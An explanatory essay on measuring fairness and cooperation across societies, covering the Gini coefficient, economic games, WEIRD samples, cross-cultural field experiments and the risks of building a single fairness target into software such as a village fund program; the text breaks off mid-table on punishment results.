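# Measuring Fairness and Cooperation Across Cultures, and the Risks of Automating One Standard

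## What it means to calibrate a fairness measure to a society

Calibrating a fairness measure to a society means adjusting it to fit the people it describes. A fairness measure is a rule for scoring how people share money, work or other goods. Economists use such measures to compare groups, and programmers build them into software that hands out money or services. People share, cooperate and object to unfairness in every society researchers have studied, but societies differ in what they treat as a fair share. A measure that works well where researchers built it can therefore mislead them elsewhere.

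### A fund and four households

Suppose a village owns a fund of 1,200 coins, and a computer program divides the fund among four households every year. The program scores each division by how equal the four payouts are. This scoring rule is a measure, which is a rule that turns behaviour, answers or outcomes into a number for how fair, cooperative or balanced they are. The programmers also chose a target, which is the score the program is meant to reach, and set it at perfect equality. The program is an automated controller because it reads the score and then moves money on its own to bring the score closer to the target. Other controllers hand out rewards or penalties rather than coins. Calibration here would mean changing the scoring rule, or the target, until it fits this village.

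Equality is the usual choice. Researchers in "algorithmic fairness" look for formulas to check whether software treats people fairly, and according to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) those formulas typically express the idea of equality. For money, the best-known formula is the Gini coefficient, which bears the name of the Italian statistician Corrado Gini:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

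Here $x_i$ is the payout to household $i$, $n$ is the number of households and $\bar{x}$ is the average payout. The numerator adds up the gaps between every pair of payouts, counting each pair twice. The denominator scales the sum so that the size of the fund doesn't affect the result. Equal payouts give 0. If one household takes everything, the result is $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.75 for four households and close to 1 for a large population.

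Say the households receive 100, 200, 300 and 600 coins. The gaps between the six pairs of households are 100, 200, 500, 100, 400 and 300, which add up to 1,600, or 3,200 counting each pair twice. The average payout is 300, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 300 = 9,600, and the Gini coefficient is 3,200 / 9,600, or about 0.33. This is well above 0, so the program pays every household 300 coins instead.

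The program has no data on household size. The four households have one, two, three and six members, and the old payouts gave each of the twelve villagers exactly 100 coins, so the Gini coefficient over villagers was 0. Under the new payouts, the person who lives alone has 300 coins, each member of the largest household has 50, and the coefficient over villagers is 0.33. The program has met its target, but it has created as much inequality between people as it removed between households.

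Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, attribute many of the harms caused by software to mismatches of this sort. They separate the idea being measured, which they call the construct, from the formula that stands in for it. Even measuring height requires some decisions, such as whether to count shoes and how to measure a person in a wheelchair, and measuring fairness requires many more. They also retell a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system added up a claimant's income correctly, but it did so over a rolling month that began on the date of the claim, which did not match how employers pay people. If wages of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April, both could fall within one such month, and the system would calculate the May benefit as if the claimant earned £2,000 a month.

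### Concept, scale and target

People who ask whether a measure "transfers" to another society usually treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether people there have the concept that the measure is supposed to capture. The second is whether a given score on the scale stands for the same amount of that concept. The third is whether the target score that the designers use at home is also the right target there.

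Tipping shows how the answers can differ. Diners in two towns agree that customers should treat waiters decently and can show it with money, so the concept is the same in both. A researcher from the first town measures decent treatment by the tip as a percentage of the bill. Waiters in her town live on tips and take 10 percent as a sign that something went wrong. In the second town, restaurants pay full wages out of menu prices and most diners leave nothing, so 10 percent is lavish. Her scale is therefore not valid in the second town, where a score that indicates meanness in the first indicates generosity. A target of 20 percent, which makes sense in the first town, would also be wrong in the second because diners would be paying for the service twice.

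The scale and the target both fail in this example, but one can fail without the other. The researcher could fix her scale by measuring a waiter's total hourly income from all sources. A score would then mean the same thing in both towns, and the townspeople could still disagree about how much a waiter should earn compared with a cook. In the village, counting coins per head would fix the scale, but the villagers might still want an uneven division, for example because one household is caring for an invalid.

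The remedies differ greatly depending on which question has the answer "no". If a society lacks the concept, there is nothing to calibrate, and researchers need a different measure. If the scale has shifted, the problem is mostly technical, and statisticians have tools for it. A target depends on what people want or ought to want, and statistics cannot determine what they ought to want.

### Three games that serve as measures

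Much of the evidence on fairness across societies comes from economic games, short experiments in which people make decisions about real money. Camerer and Fehr's *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* presents these games as tools for measuring norms (a group's shared expectations about what people ought to do) and social preferences (how people rank different divisions of money between themselves and others).

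In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a second player, who knows how large the sum is. If the second player accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. Two people who cared only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer, because the second player would gain more by accepting it than by refusing. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, summarizes earlier experiments in which university students most often offered half, offered 40 to 45 percent on average, and rejected offers of 20 percent about half the time. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income barely changed these results.

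In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse the split. Among students, the most common gift is nothing, and the average falls to between 20 and 30 percent. So part of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game is probably fear of refusal, and an ultimatum offer alone does not cleanly measure how fair-minded the proposer is.

In the public goods game, each player receives some money and privately decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by half, or doubles it, and splits the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. With four players, ten coins each and a fund that grows by half, everyone ends up with 15 coins if everyone contributes everything. If one player keeps her ten coins while the other three contribute theirs, she ends up with 21.25 and the others get 11.25 each. Each coin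 a player contributes returns only 0.375 of a coin to her, whatever the others do. Students who play once contribute 40 to 60 percent on average, though most of them put in either everything or nothing. When the same group plays repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that societies may score differently in these games because players interpret the situation differently, rather than because some societies are fairer or more cooperative. One good reason to take this seriously is that experimenters usually describe the games in bare terms, with no mention of gifts or donations. Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences and constraints*, point out that this leaves it unclear which everyday situation the players have in mind. Anonymity is also a difficulty, because in a small village where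 people rarely deal with strangers, a player knows that the unseen partner must be one of the neighbours who turned up that day.

Pisor and colleagues still defend the games, provided that all the participants understand them in a similar way, but one of their own cases shows that a score alone can leave players' motives unclear. Among the Tsimane', a people of lowland Bolivia with little access to roads, players divided coins among strangers shown in photographs, some of them Tsimane' and some from other groups. Players were 60 percent less likely to give a coin to someone from a group that they thought had good access to markets. They may have been favouring their own group or giving to those in greater need, and the score cannot separate the two motives. In interviews afterwards, players often said that they preferred to give to whoever needed the money more, and the Tsimane' commonly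 regard themselves as poorer than their neighbours. But people like to give creditable reasons for what they have done, so the interviews don't settle the matter.

### Culture, and why a country is a rough stand-in for it

For calibration, culture is the set of norms, beliefs, values and practices that people learn from one another and share within a group. The learning part of this definition comes from the evolutionary theorists Richerson and Boyd. *Defining and explaining culture* (2008) discusses their definition of culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect how they behave. Taras, Steel and Kirkman observe in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016) that most definitions of culture include sharing. If the members of a group do not share a value, a researcher who measures it is studying individual personalities rather than culture.

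Researchers who want to compare cultures mostly compare countries, because nationality is easy to check. Taras and colleagues tested how well country stands in for culture by pooling 558 studies that used the cultural values framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. About 80 percent of the variation in values lay within countries. Some of that variation must be ordinary difference between individuals rather than between cultures, and behaviour in games may follow a different pattern from values, which researchers mostly measure by questionnaire. Even so, a national average is a poor guide to the values of any particular village.

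A country can stand in for a culture when its residents resemble each other and differ from people elsewhere. Schools, media and political institutions contribute to both, since they tend to stop at the border. But borders can be arbitrary. British officials created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. In such states, tribal traditions often influence people more than national institutions do. Taras and colleagues think it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries.

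Another approach is to measure how far apart two societies are. *Beyond Western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* does this with the fixation index, a statistic from evolutionary theory, and gives each society's distance from the United States and from China. These distances are more informative than a list of nationalities, but they would not help the programmers of the village fund very much, because they need to know whether these four households count by household or by person.

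### The trouble with WEIRD samples

The student results above are similar across many countries, but Henrich and colleagues, in the paper that summarises them, object that this similarity is weak evidence about human beings in general. Nearly all the players are university students, who differ from one another far less than people do worldwide. Students may not even be typical of their own countries. Henrich and colleagues (2005) mention in a note to the published version that non-student adults in industrialised societies give 40 to 50 percent on average in the dictator game, nearly twice what students give.

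Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) named this worry a few years later in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, where they coined "WEIRD" for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited a count showing that 96 percent of the samples in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12 percent of the world's population, and that 68 percent came from the United States. They reviewed comparative studies of perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other subjects, and concluded that WEIRD people are often at the extremes of the human range, so findings from these samples may not hold for people in general. They still expected human minds to have many similarities, but complained that nobody could identify them reliably from such samples.

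The samples have changed slowly since then. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) reviewed the human-subjects research that six leading psychology journals published in 2024 and found that 59 percent of the samples were still American. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, found that 67.6 percent of the samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023 came from Western countries. Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7 percent, and the articles did not specify a country for another 13.1 percent.

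Someone designing a fairness measure risks treating a local habit as a fact about people in general. A programmer who reads that players usually offer half may well set half as the target, even though the evidence for it would come mostly from undergraduates.

### What people think fair, and what is fair

Better samples would give a more accurate picture of what each society considers fair, but they would not show that the society is right. If a survey finds that nine in ten villagers want the fund divided per head, that finding describes what villagers want, and other researchers can check it. If nine in ten wanted widows to get nothing, the survey could be just as accurate, and a program that took its target from it would pay widows nothing. Whether a community's own standard should prevail in such a case is a disputed ethical question.

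Jacobs and Wallach explain how to tell whether an argument about fairness is over modelling assumptions or values. Philosophers call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. People who share an understanding but disagree about the best formula for it are arguing about modelling assumptions. If they start from different understandings, they are arguing about values, even if they discuss only formulas. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about values openly, because mathematics makes these arguments harder to follow for the people the system will affect most.

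The choice between counting households and counting people in the formula could also reflect a disagreement about whether the fund belongs to families or to individuals. Villagers who have never seen a Gini coefficient could have strong and reasonable opinions about that. A wrong answer in a survey report has no effect until somebody acts on it, but the program distributes money every year according to its programmers' answer, whether or not anyone in the village knows that the programmers had to choose one.

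## What people in different societies treat as a fair share

People in different societies have different ideas of a fair share, which makes the village fund harder to program. For some years, experiments showed little sign of this variation. University students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta all played the ultimatum game similarly. Then in 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took the game to the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers there offered about a quarter of the money on average, and the people receiving the offers almost always accepted.

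### Bargaining in fifteen small societies

A single odd result might have been an accident of the experiment, so Henrich and colleagues repeated the experiment elsewhere. Twelve experienced field researchers ran games in fifteen small societies in twelve countries. The societies included foragers, slash-and-burn farmers, nomadic herders and settled smallholders. In each society, anonymous pairs played the ultimatum game once for at least a day's wages, with 564 pairs in all. Six of the societies also played a public goods game, and three played the dictator game.

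Average ultimatum offers ran from 26 to 58 percent of the money, against 40 to 50 percent in industrialised countries. Refusals varied at least as much, as a selection of the groups shows:

| Group | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
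| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane' (Bolivia) | 37% | 50% and 30% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 20% and 50% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 15% and 25% | 1 of 21 |

Several societies accepted offers that many students would have turned down. Nearly half of the Tsimane' offers were 30 percent or less, and nobody refused any of them. Among the Quichua of Ecuador, 57 percent of offers were that low, and again nobody refused. It is hard to tell from this whether the players thought 30 percent was fair, or thought it unfair but not worth giving up money over. Among the Hadza, who live by hunting and gathering, proposers also often made low offers, but responders refused 43 percent of the offers of 20 percent or less. A researcher looking for a single Hadza standard for a fair offer would get different answers from proposers and responders.

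The Au and the Gnau refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below half. Someone who cared only about money, or who simply disliked getting less than the other player, would not refuse an offer above half. A likely reason is that accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in debt to the giver. Whatever the reason, a scoring rule that counts a higher offer as a fairer one doesn't work for these two groups.

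Henrich and colleagues also tried to separate proposers' sense of fairness from their fear of refusal. For each society where refusals followed a pattern, they estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most, given how often people there refused offers of each size. Average offers were higher than this in every society, and clearly higher in about half of them. Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain the gap. To account for the offers among the Shona of Zimbabwe, a player would have to value a 50% chance of nine dollars the same as a guaranteed four cents. But proposers who didn't know how often their neighbours would refuse, and assumed the worst, would have made roughly the offers that the researchers saw. So a high offer may come from a sense of fairness, caution, or a wish not to insult anyone.

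In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse the offer. The Orma gave 31 percent on average, the Tsimane' 32 percent and the Hadza 20 percent. Few or no players in these groups kept everything, although that is the most common choice among students. The Tsimane' gave only slightly less than in the ultimatum game, as one might expect, since their partners in that game never refused an offer.

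In the public goods game, average contributions ranged from 22 percent among the Machiguenga to 65 percent among the Aché. When the same experimenter ran the game at the University of Michigan, a third of the students contributed nothing and about a quarter contributed everything. The Tsimane' contributed 54 percent on average, well within the usual student range, but only 5 percent of them contributed nothing and 1.5 percent everything. Two societies can have the same average even if people in one mostly contribute everything or nothing and nearly everyone in the other contributes about half. A controller that took 54 percent as its target would miss this difference in their norms.

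### Markets, religion and the size of communities

Differences between groups explained these results better than differences between individuals. Sex, age and wealth predicted little, and what they did predict in one society often did not hold in another. Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on two scales, using what the field researchers knew of daily life in each. The first, "payoffs to cooperation", is how much people gain by working with others outside the family. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need a crew to catch anything, ranked highest, and the Machiguenga, Quichua and Tsimane', whose families largely provide for themselves, ranked lowest. The second, "market integration", is how much people depend on buying, selling and working for wages.

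Groups that ranked higher on either scale tended to make higher offers. A rough check using the published table gives a correlation across the fifteen societies of about 0.8 between average offers and the cooperation ranking, and about 0.5 between average offers and the market ranking. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.) Leaving out Lamalera, which had the highest offers, lowers these figures to about 0.7 and 0.4. Among the exceptions, Torguud and Kazakh herders in Mongolia trade a great deal but offered only about 35 percent, though this isn't strong evidence because each group had only ten pairs of players. The Aché trade much less and offered 48 percent.

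A second round of the project replaced the researchers' own ranking of market integration, which left room for judgement, with the percentage of calories that people buy rather than grow, hunt or gather. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues published the results in 2010 as *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. They visited fifteen populations, some of them new, where people played the dictator and ultimatum games and a third game, in which an onlooker could pay to punish a proposer for a low offer. Populations that bought more of their food made higher offers. People who took part in a world religion (Islam or Christianity) also made higher offers, though not in every game. People in larger communities were more willing to punish.

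Henrich and his co-authors think that markets and world religions spread norms for dealing fairly with strangers, and that large communities need punishment to maintain those norms. This fits the data, but so do some other explanations. People with fair-minded habits may find it easier to take up trade. People who buy food from strangers every week may also recognise the games as a familiar kind of exchange, while people who seldom use money may not. In that case, the games partly measure how familiar they feel to the players.

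### Villages of one people

Both rounds mostly sampled one or a few communities per society, so an apparent difference between two societies could be a difference between two places. Lamba and Mace made this objection in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011). They ran a public goods game in sixteen villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, and added a task involving decisions about salt, which the villagers value highly. The villages differed from one another about as much as whole societies had differed in the earlier work. Some of the variation was associated with players' age and the size of their social networks, and decisions about salt were associated with village size. Lamba and Mace concluded that local circumstances drive at least part of the variation that other researchers had attributed to culture.

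The earlier data contain a hint of the same pattern. Hadza players offered 40 percent on average in large camps and 27 percent in small ones. That 13-point gap is about two-fifths the size of the 32-point gap between the most and least generous of the fifteen societies.

Henrich and other members of the original team replied in a 2012 letter, *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*. Some of the spread between villages is surely due to chance. If twenty people play in a village and their contributions typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, the village's score could easily be ten points too high or too low. But there is also evidence for a cultural effect from neighbours who share an environment but not a culture. In Chile, Mapuche farmers contributed 34 percent in the public goods game, while their non-Mapuche neighbours, whom they call Huinca, contributed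 58 percent. With only twelve players in each group, though, chance could account for a fair amount of that difference too.

The outcome of this argument matters less for calibration than for theories of human evolution. If villages of one people really differ this much, a programmer cannot look up the norm for "the Pahari Korwa" and apply it to a particular village, whether the differences come from culture or from the number of neighbours.

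An anonymous game for cash may not capture local norms at all. Baumard and Sperber worry that players in different places may be interpreting the game differently. In *Collective Action in Action* (2008), Gurven and Winking compared how Tsimane' villagers played with how they behaved at home, for example in sharing food and helping with village projects. A person's generosity in the games was a poor guide to their generosity outside them, so a score from a game is weak evidence about how a community shares things when everybody knows everybody. People do still show concern for fairness outside the laboratory. Fehr and Wu list many cases, such as workers who slacken after a pay cut that they consider unfair and citizens who protest against perceived injustice.

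### Who earned the money

Bargaining games are also limited as a source of targets because the money usually comes from the experimenter and neither player has done anything to deserve it. According to *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), nearly every view of fairness implies an equal split in that situation, so the games can't distinguish between these views. The views differ when one person has worked harder or had better luck.

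Suppose Ana weaves 30 baskets and Ben weaves 10. By chance, a buyer who pays one coin per basket reaches Ana, and a buyer who pays five coins reaches Ben. Ana earns 30 coins and Ben earns 50, which makes 80 in all. Almås and colleagues distinguish three views of what each should end up with:

- An **egalitarian** accepts no inequality, whatever its source, and gives each of them 40.
- A **meritocrat** accepts inequality that comes from performance and rejects inequality that comes from luck. Ana wove three quarters of the baskets, so she gets 60 coins and Ben gets 20.
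- A **libertarian** accepts both, provided that nobody cheated, and leaves Ana with 30 and Ben with 50.

In symbols, if person $i$ produces $a_i$ at a price $p_i$ outside her control, and the total earnings are $X$, then the fair amounts for person $i$ are

$$m^E = \frac{X}{2}, \qquad m^M = \frac{a_i}{a_i + a_j}X, \qquad m^L = \frac{a_i p_i}{a_i p_i + a_j p_j}X$$

for the egalitarian, the meritocrat and the libertarian respectively.

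The Gini coefficient measures how far a distribution is from equality, so using it to measure unfairness assumes the egalitarian view. A meritocrat would see nothing unfair in the division of 60 and 20, but by this measure it would be quite unfair. Almås and colleagues discuss adjusting such measures to capture the distance from a fair distribution instead of an equal one. This is easy to calculate, but somebody still has to decide which distribution is fair.

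### The experiment in sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) measured how common these views are in an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. The participants were spectators who divided money between two other people and had no stake in the result, so neither greed nor a proposer's fear of refusal could affect their choices.

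An earlier presentation of the data, also called *Fairness Across the World* (2020), describes the design. The polling company Gallup recruited representative samples in 2018, with at least 1,000 people in each country and over 3,600 in China. Together the countries hold about 80 percent of the world's population. Each spectator decided for a real pair of workers from an online labour market, and all the workers came from the same pool, whatever the spectator's country. One worker in each pair had earned six dollars and the other nothing, with the amounts adjusted to local prices.

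A computer assigned each spectator at random to one of three versions of the situation, which experimenters call treatments:

| Treatment | Why one worker had all the money | What the spectator could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A lottery | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 |
| Merit | That worker was more productive | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 |
| Efficiency | A lottery | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 and $2 |

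In the Efficiency treatment, redistribution wastes money. The richer worker loses two dollars for every dollar the poorer one gains, so an equal split leaves only four of the original six dollars. Economists have traditionally seen this waste as the main argument against redistribution, and the treatment measures how much ordinary people care about it.

Almås and colleagues scored each choice by dividing the gap between the two payments by their sum. Leaving everything with one worker scores 1, the middle option scores 0.5 and an equal split scores 0. They call this score a Gini coefficient, but it is twice the usual Gini coefficient, which can't go above 0.5 for two people. They also made their plan public before they looked at any data, which makes it harder to pick whichever comparison looks good afterwards. *Fairness Across the World* (2019), their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public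 record of economists' experiments, lists a planned sample of 20,000 people in each treatment.

### Working out the shares of each view

Each spectator made only one choice, in one treatment, which isn't enough to classify anyone. Someone who splits the money equally in the Luck treatment could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, since both object to inequality from a lottery. Almås and colleagues therefore compare whole groups. A computer assigned spectators to treatments at random, so the Luck and Merit groups should hold the same mix of views.

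In a hypothetical country, for example, 40 percent of spectators might leave the workers with unequal pay in the Luck treatment, and 85 percent might do so in the Merit treatment.

1. Only libertarians accept inequality that comes from luck. The 40 percent who accepted it in the Luck treatment are therefore the share of libertarians.
2. Only egalitarians insist on equal pay when one worker has performed better. In the Merit treatment, 15 percent did so, and they are the share of egalitarians.
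3. Libertarians and meritocrats both accept inequality in the Merit treatment, and together they make up 85 percent. Taking away the 40 percent who are libertarians leaves 45 percent who are meritocrats.

If $U_L$ and $U_M$ are the shares of spectators who leave pay unequal in the Luck and Merit treatments, then the share of libertarians is $U_L$, the share of egalitarians is $1 - U_M$, and the remaining share, $U_M - U_L$, is meritocrats.

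The subtraction in the third step depends on the assumption that nobody accepts inequality from luck but rejects inequality from performance. Some people may hold that view, for example because they think a lottery treats both workers alike, whereas a contest humiliates the loser. If 5 percent of the country held it, an estimate of 45 percent meritocrats would mean a true share of 50 percent.

The middle option is also hard to classify. A spectator who moves $1.50 to the loser of a lottery has objected to the result but left it unequal, and the rule above counts this person as a libertarian. A stricter rule could count only those who leave all six dollars with the winner, but then some people would fit none of the three views. In the Merit treatment, the more productive worker took everything, even if she was only slightly ahead. A spectator who believes in pay in proportion to output might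 well pick the middle option there, since none of the three choices matches that proportion exactly.

### How the countries differ

Over the whole sample, telling spectators that the richer worker had performed better raised the inequality score by 0.259 compared with the lottery. The score would rise about as much if a quarter of all spectators switched from an equal split to leaving the money as it was. Making redistribution wasteful, so that an equal split destroyed a third of the money, raised the score by only 0.050. People clearly accepted more inequality when redistribution was wasteful in roughly a third of the countries, but there was little measurable difference in the rest.

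People in different countries disagree mainly about luck. Spectators in rich countries were much less willing than those elsewhere to let a lottery winner keep everything. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report that the share of meritocrats rises with national income, with a correlation of 0.62, and is small in China, India and many low- and middle-income countries. They suggest that scholars' focus on meritocracy may reflect a Western concern rather than a global one. They do not know what causes the link with income. Living under institutions that reward merit may lead people to think such rewards are fair, or people who already think so may build those institutions.

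The country rankings in the 2020 presentation show that "the West and the rest" is only a rough description. The table below ranks countries from 1, where spectators left the least inequality in place, to 60, where they left the most. The last column ranks them by how much more inequality people accepted when performance was the cause, with 1 for the smallest difference.

| Country | Luck | Merit | Difference between Merit and Luck |
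|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

Countries ranked next to each other in such a list can easily swap places by chance, but larger gaps deserve attention. Egypt, Turkey and Jordan are all among the ten countries where the cause of inequality mattered most, ahead of the United States, France and Switzerland. Germany is in the lower half.

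The cause of the inequality made little difference in either India or Bangladesh, so a programmer with only the last column might mistakenly give both countries the same target. Indian spectators were unusually willing to leave lottery winnings alone, while Bangladeshi spectators shared more than those anywhere else when one worker had outperformed the other. A fund that let lucky households keep their windfalls would therefore suit the average Indian spectator fairly well, but the average Bangladeshi spectator less well. A fund that paid by output would not suit the average Bangladeshi spectator much better.

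People within a country also hold different views. An earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians. The share of meritocrats was about the same in both countries, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. The experiment also gives reason not to read too much into the country rankings. Performance raised accepted inequality by about 20 points in the United States and 15 in Norway, whereas the study of sixty countries found the larger effect in Norway. Spectators in the earlier experiment could redistribute any amount, while those in the later study had three options.

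People who agree about fairness can still disagree about policy because they have different beliefs about the facts. Two meritocrats will disagree about a tax on the rich if one thinks the rich worked for their money and the other thinks they were lucky. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, compared games with surveys in the United States and five European countries. Beliefs about merit strongly predicted meritocrats' views on taxes and benefits, and were less predictive of everyone else's. Fairness views in the games were also associated with large differences in support for such policies, which is some evidence that choices about six dollars reflect something people care about in ordinary life.

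In the experiment, the researchers told every spectator why one worker had all the money, but nobody can provide the program that runs the village fund with the reason one household is richer than another. To follow a meritocratic standard, the program would need a way to separate effort from luck, and the villagers might well dispute the result even if they all agreed with the standard.

### When people leave the money where it is

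The finding about China is the most surprising in the study, given the country's long history of selecting officials by examination. The finding depends on treating a decision to leave the money alone as a view about fairness. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024) proposes that Chinese participants may instead be more reluctant to intervene when a decision has real consequences for somebody.

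They tested this on students at elite universities in China and France by varying the two workers' starting split. A libertarian and a person who doesn't want to interfere behave identically when the starting split is six dollars to nothing. The two can behave differently when the split is close to equal, because only the person reluctant to interfere has a reason to leave it alone regardless of who earned what. Chinese students left the starting split in place more often than French students did, whether it was very unequal or fairly equal. Among students who changed the split, the Chinese distinguished between merit and luck much as the French did.

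Elite students don't represent China well, so this doesn't overturn a result from more than 3,600 people. But it credibly explains how the method could misclassify hesitation as a libertarian view. This could also have happened, to some extent, in other countries where many people left the money alone.

The word "luck" may also cause difficulties. Bertil Tungodden, who co-wrote the sixty-country study, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in some cultures do not believe in luck and see a meaning in every event. A spectator with this belief may think the winner of a lottery was meant to have the money. She would then be answering a different question from a Norwegian spectator, because the concept of luck would not carry over. If this is common, adjusting the scores will not fix the problem.

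### How children divide rewards

If views about merit are learned, they should change as children grow up and diverge between societies. There is evidence for both. In Norway, most children in the fifth grade are egalitarians, and from the seventh grade on most are meritocrats. The cause is uncertain because children's brains develop over the same years in which they receive school marks, as Almås and colleagues note in their 2022 review. An experiment in the United States gives firmer evidence that surroundings affect children's views. Researchers randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time pre-school, a programme for their parents, or neither. More than two years after the programme ended, the children who had gone to pre-school were more egalitarian than those who had received neither.

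Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello compared children in three societies in *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015). Pairs of children did a job together, with one contributing more than the other, and divided the rewards. German children divided them almost exactly in proportion to the work. Samburu children, from a Kenyan herding society where elders have authority over the young, took no account of who had done more. Children of the Hai||om, a Namibian people who live partly by hunting and gathering, divided the rewards more equally than either other group and gave merit only a small role.

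Adults in different societies also differ in how much inequality between children they accept. Cappelen, Falch, Huang and Tungodden asked more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway whether to even out the payments to two children who had done the same task when only one had received money. Urban (2025) reports in *Fair or Unfair?* that the Norwegians were far more willing to do so. A child in Shanghai will probably see unequal rewards go uncorrected more often than a child in Norway, and may come to regard them as normal.

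### What the samples have in common

Blake and colleagues came closest to separating the parts of fairness that societies share from the parts that vary between them in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015). They offered pairs of children unequal portions of food, and one child in each pair could accept the division or reject it, in which case neither got anything. In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than their partner. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, but only in three societies: the United States, Canada and Uganda.

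The experiments with adults show a similar pattern. In all fifteen small societies, players made some choices that people who cared only about their own money would not make. Across the sixty countries combined, people accepted inequality more readily when someone had worked for it. But the size of a decent offer, the right response to a generous one, and what a lucky winner is entitled to keep all vary, both within and between countries. A program could reasonably assume that people everywhere mind being treated unfairly, but these experiments give it no basis for setting a target of 50 percent, or any other percentage, in a village without asking the people who live there.

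## What counts as cooperation and as balance

Experimenters can measure cooperation by counting how much people put into a common fund, which seems easier than measuring fairness, but the amount depends on the rules of the game. In a public goods game where players cannot punish each other, students in Muscat contribute slightly more than students in Boston. Allowing punishment nearly doubles the Boston students' contributions and leaves the Muscat students' contributions about the same.

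Balance is even harder to define because people use the word for several things. A relationship that is balanced in one sense can be badly unbalanced in another.

### Punishment in sixteen cities

The Muscat and Boston results come from Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. They ran the public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, choosing undergraduates of similar age and middle-class background to reduce the chance that differences between cities came from wealth or education. Students played anonymously at computers in groups of four. Each group stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it.

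In each round, a player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. Every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four group members. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and can assign up to ten deduction points to each of them. Each point costs the sender one token and the receiver three, and players don't learn who punished them.

If $c_i$ is player $i$'s contribution and $p_{ij}$ is the number of points that player $i$ assigns to player $j$, then player $i$ earns

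$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j - \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} - 3\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ji}$$

Suppose four players contribute 20, 20, 15 and 5 tokens. The contributions total 60, so each player gets 24 tokens from the fund plus whatever they kept.

| Player | Contributes | Earns before punishment | Points assigned | Points received | Final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 20 | 24 | 4 (to Rafi) | 3 | 11 |
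| Oleg | 20 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Petra | 15 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Rafi | 5 | 39 | 3 (to Mira) | 4 | 24 |

Rafi is a free rider, meaning that he contributes less than the others and profits from what they put in. Mira pays 4 tokens to remove 12 of his. Rafi pays 3 to remove 9 of hers, even though she contributed everything she had. Together, these punishments destroy 28 of the group's 116 tokens, leaving 88, only 8 more than the players would have had if they had all kept their tokens and punished no one.

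Herrmann and colleagues call Rafi's move antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2025) describes an earlier reanalysis that instead counted "perverse" punishment, which means punishing anyone who contributed more than the group's average. If Rafi had punished Petra, who contributed exactly the average of 15, his move would have been antisocial but not perverse.

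### What the students did

Without punishment, contributions dwindled over the ten rounds in almost every city. With punishment they held steady or rose, but at very different levels, from 29 percent of the tokens in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in half of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
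| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
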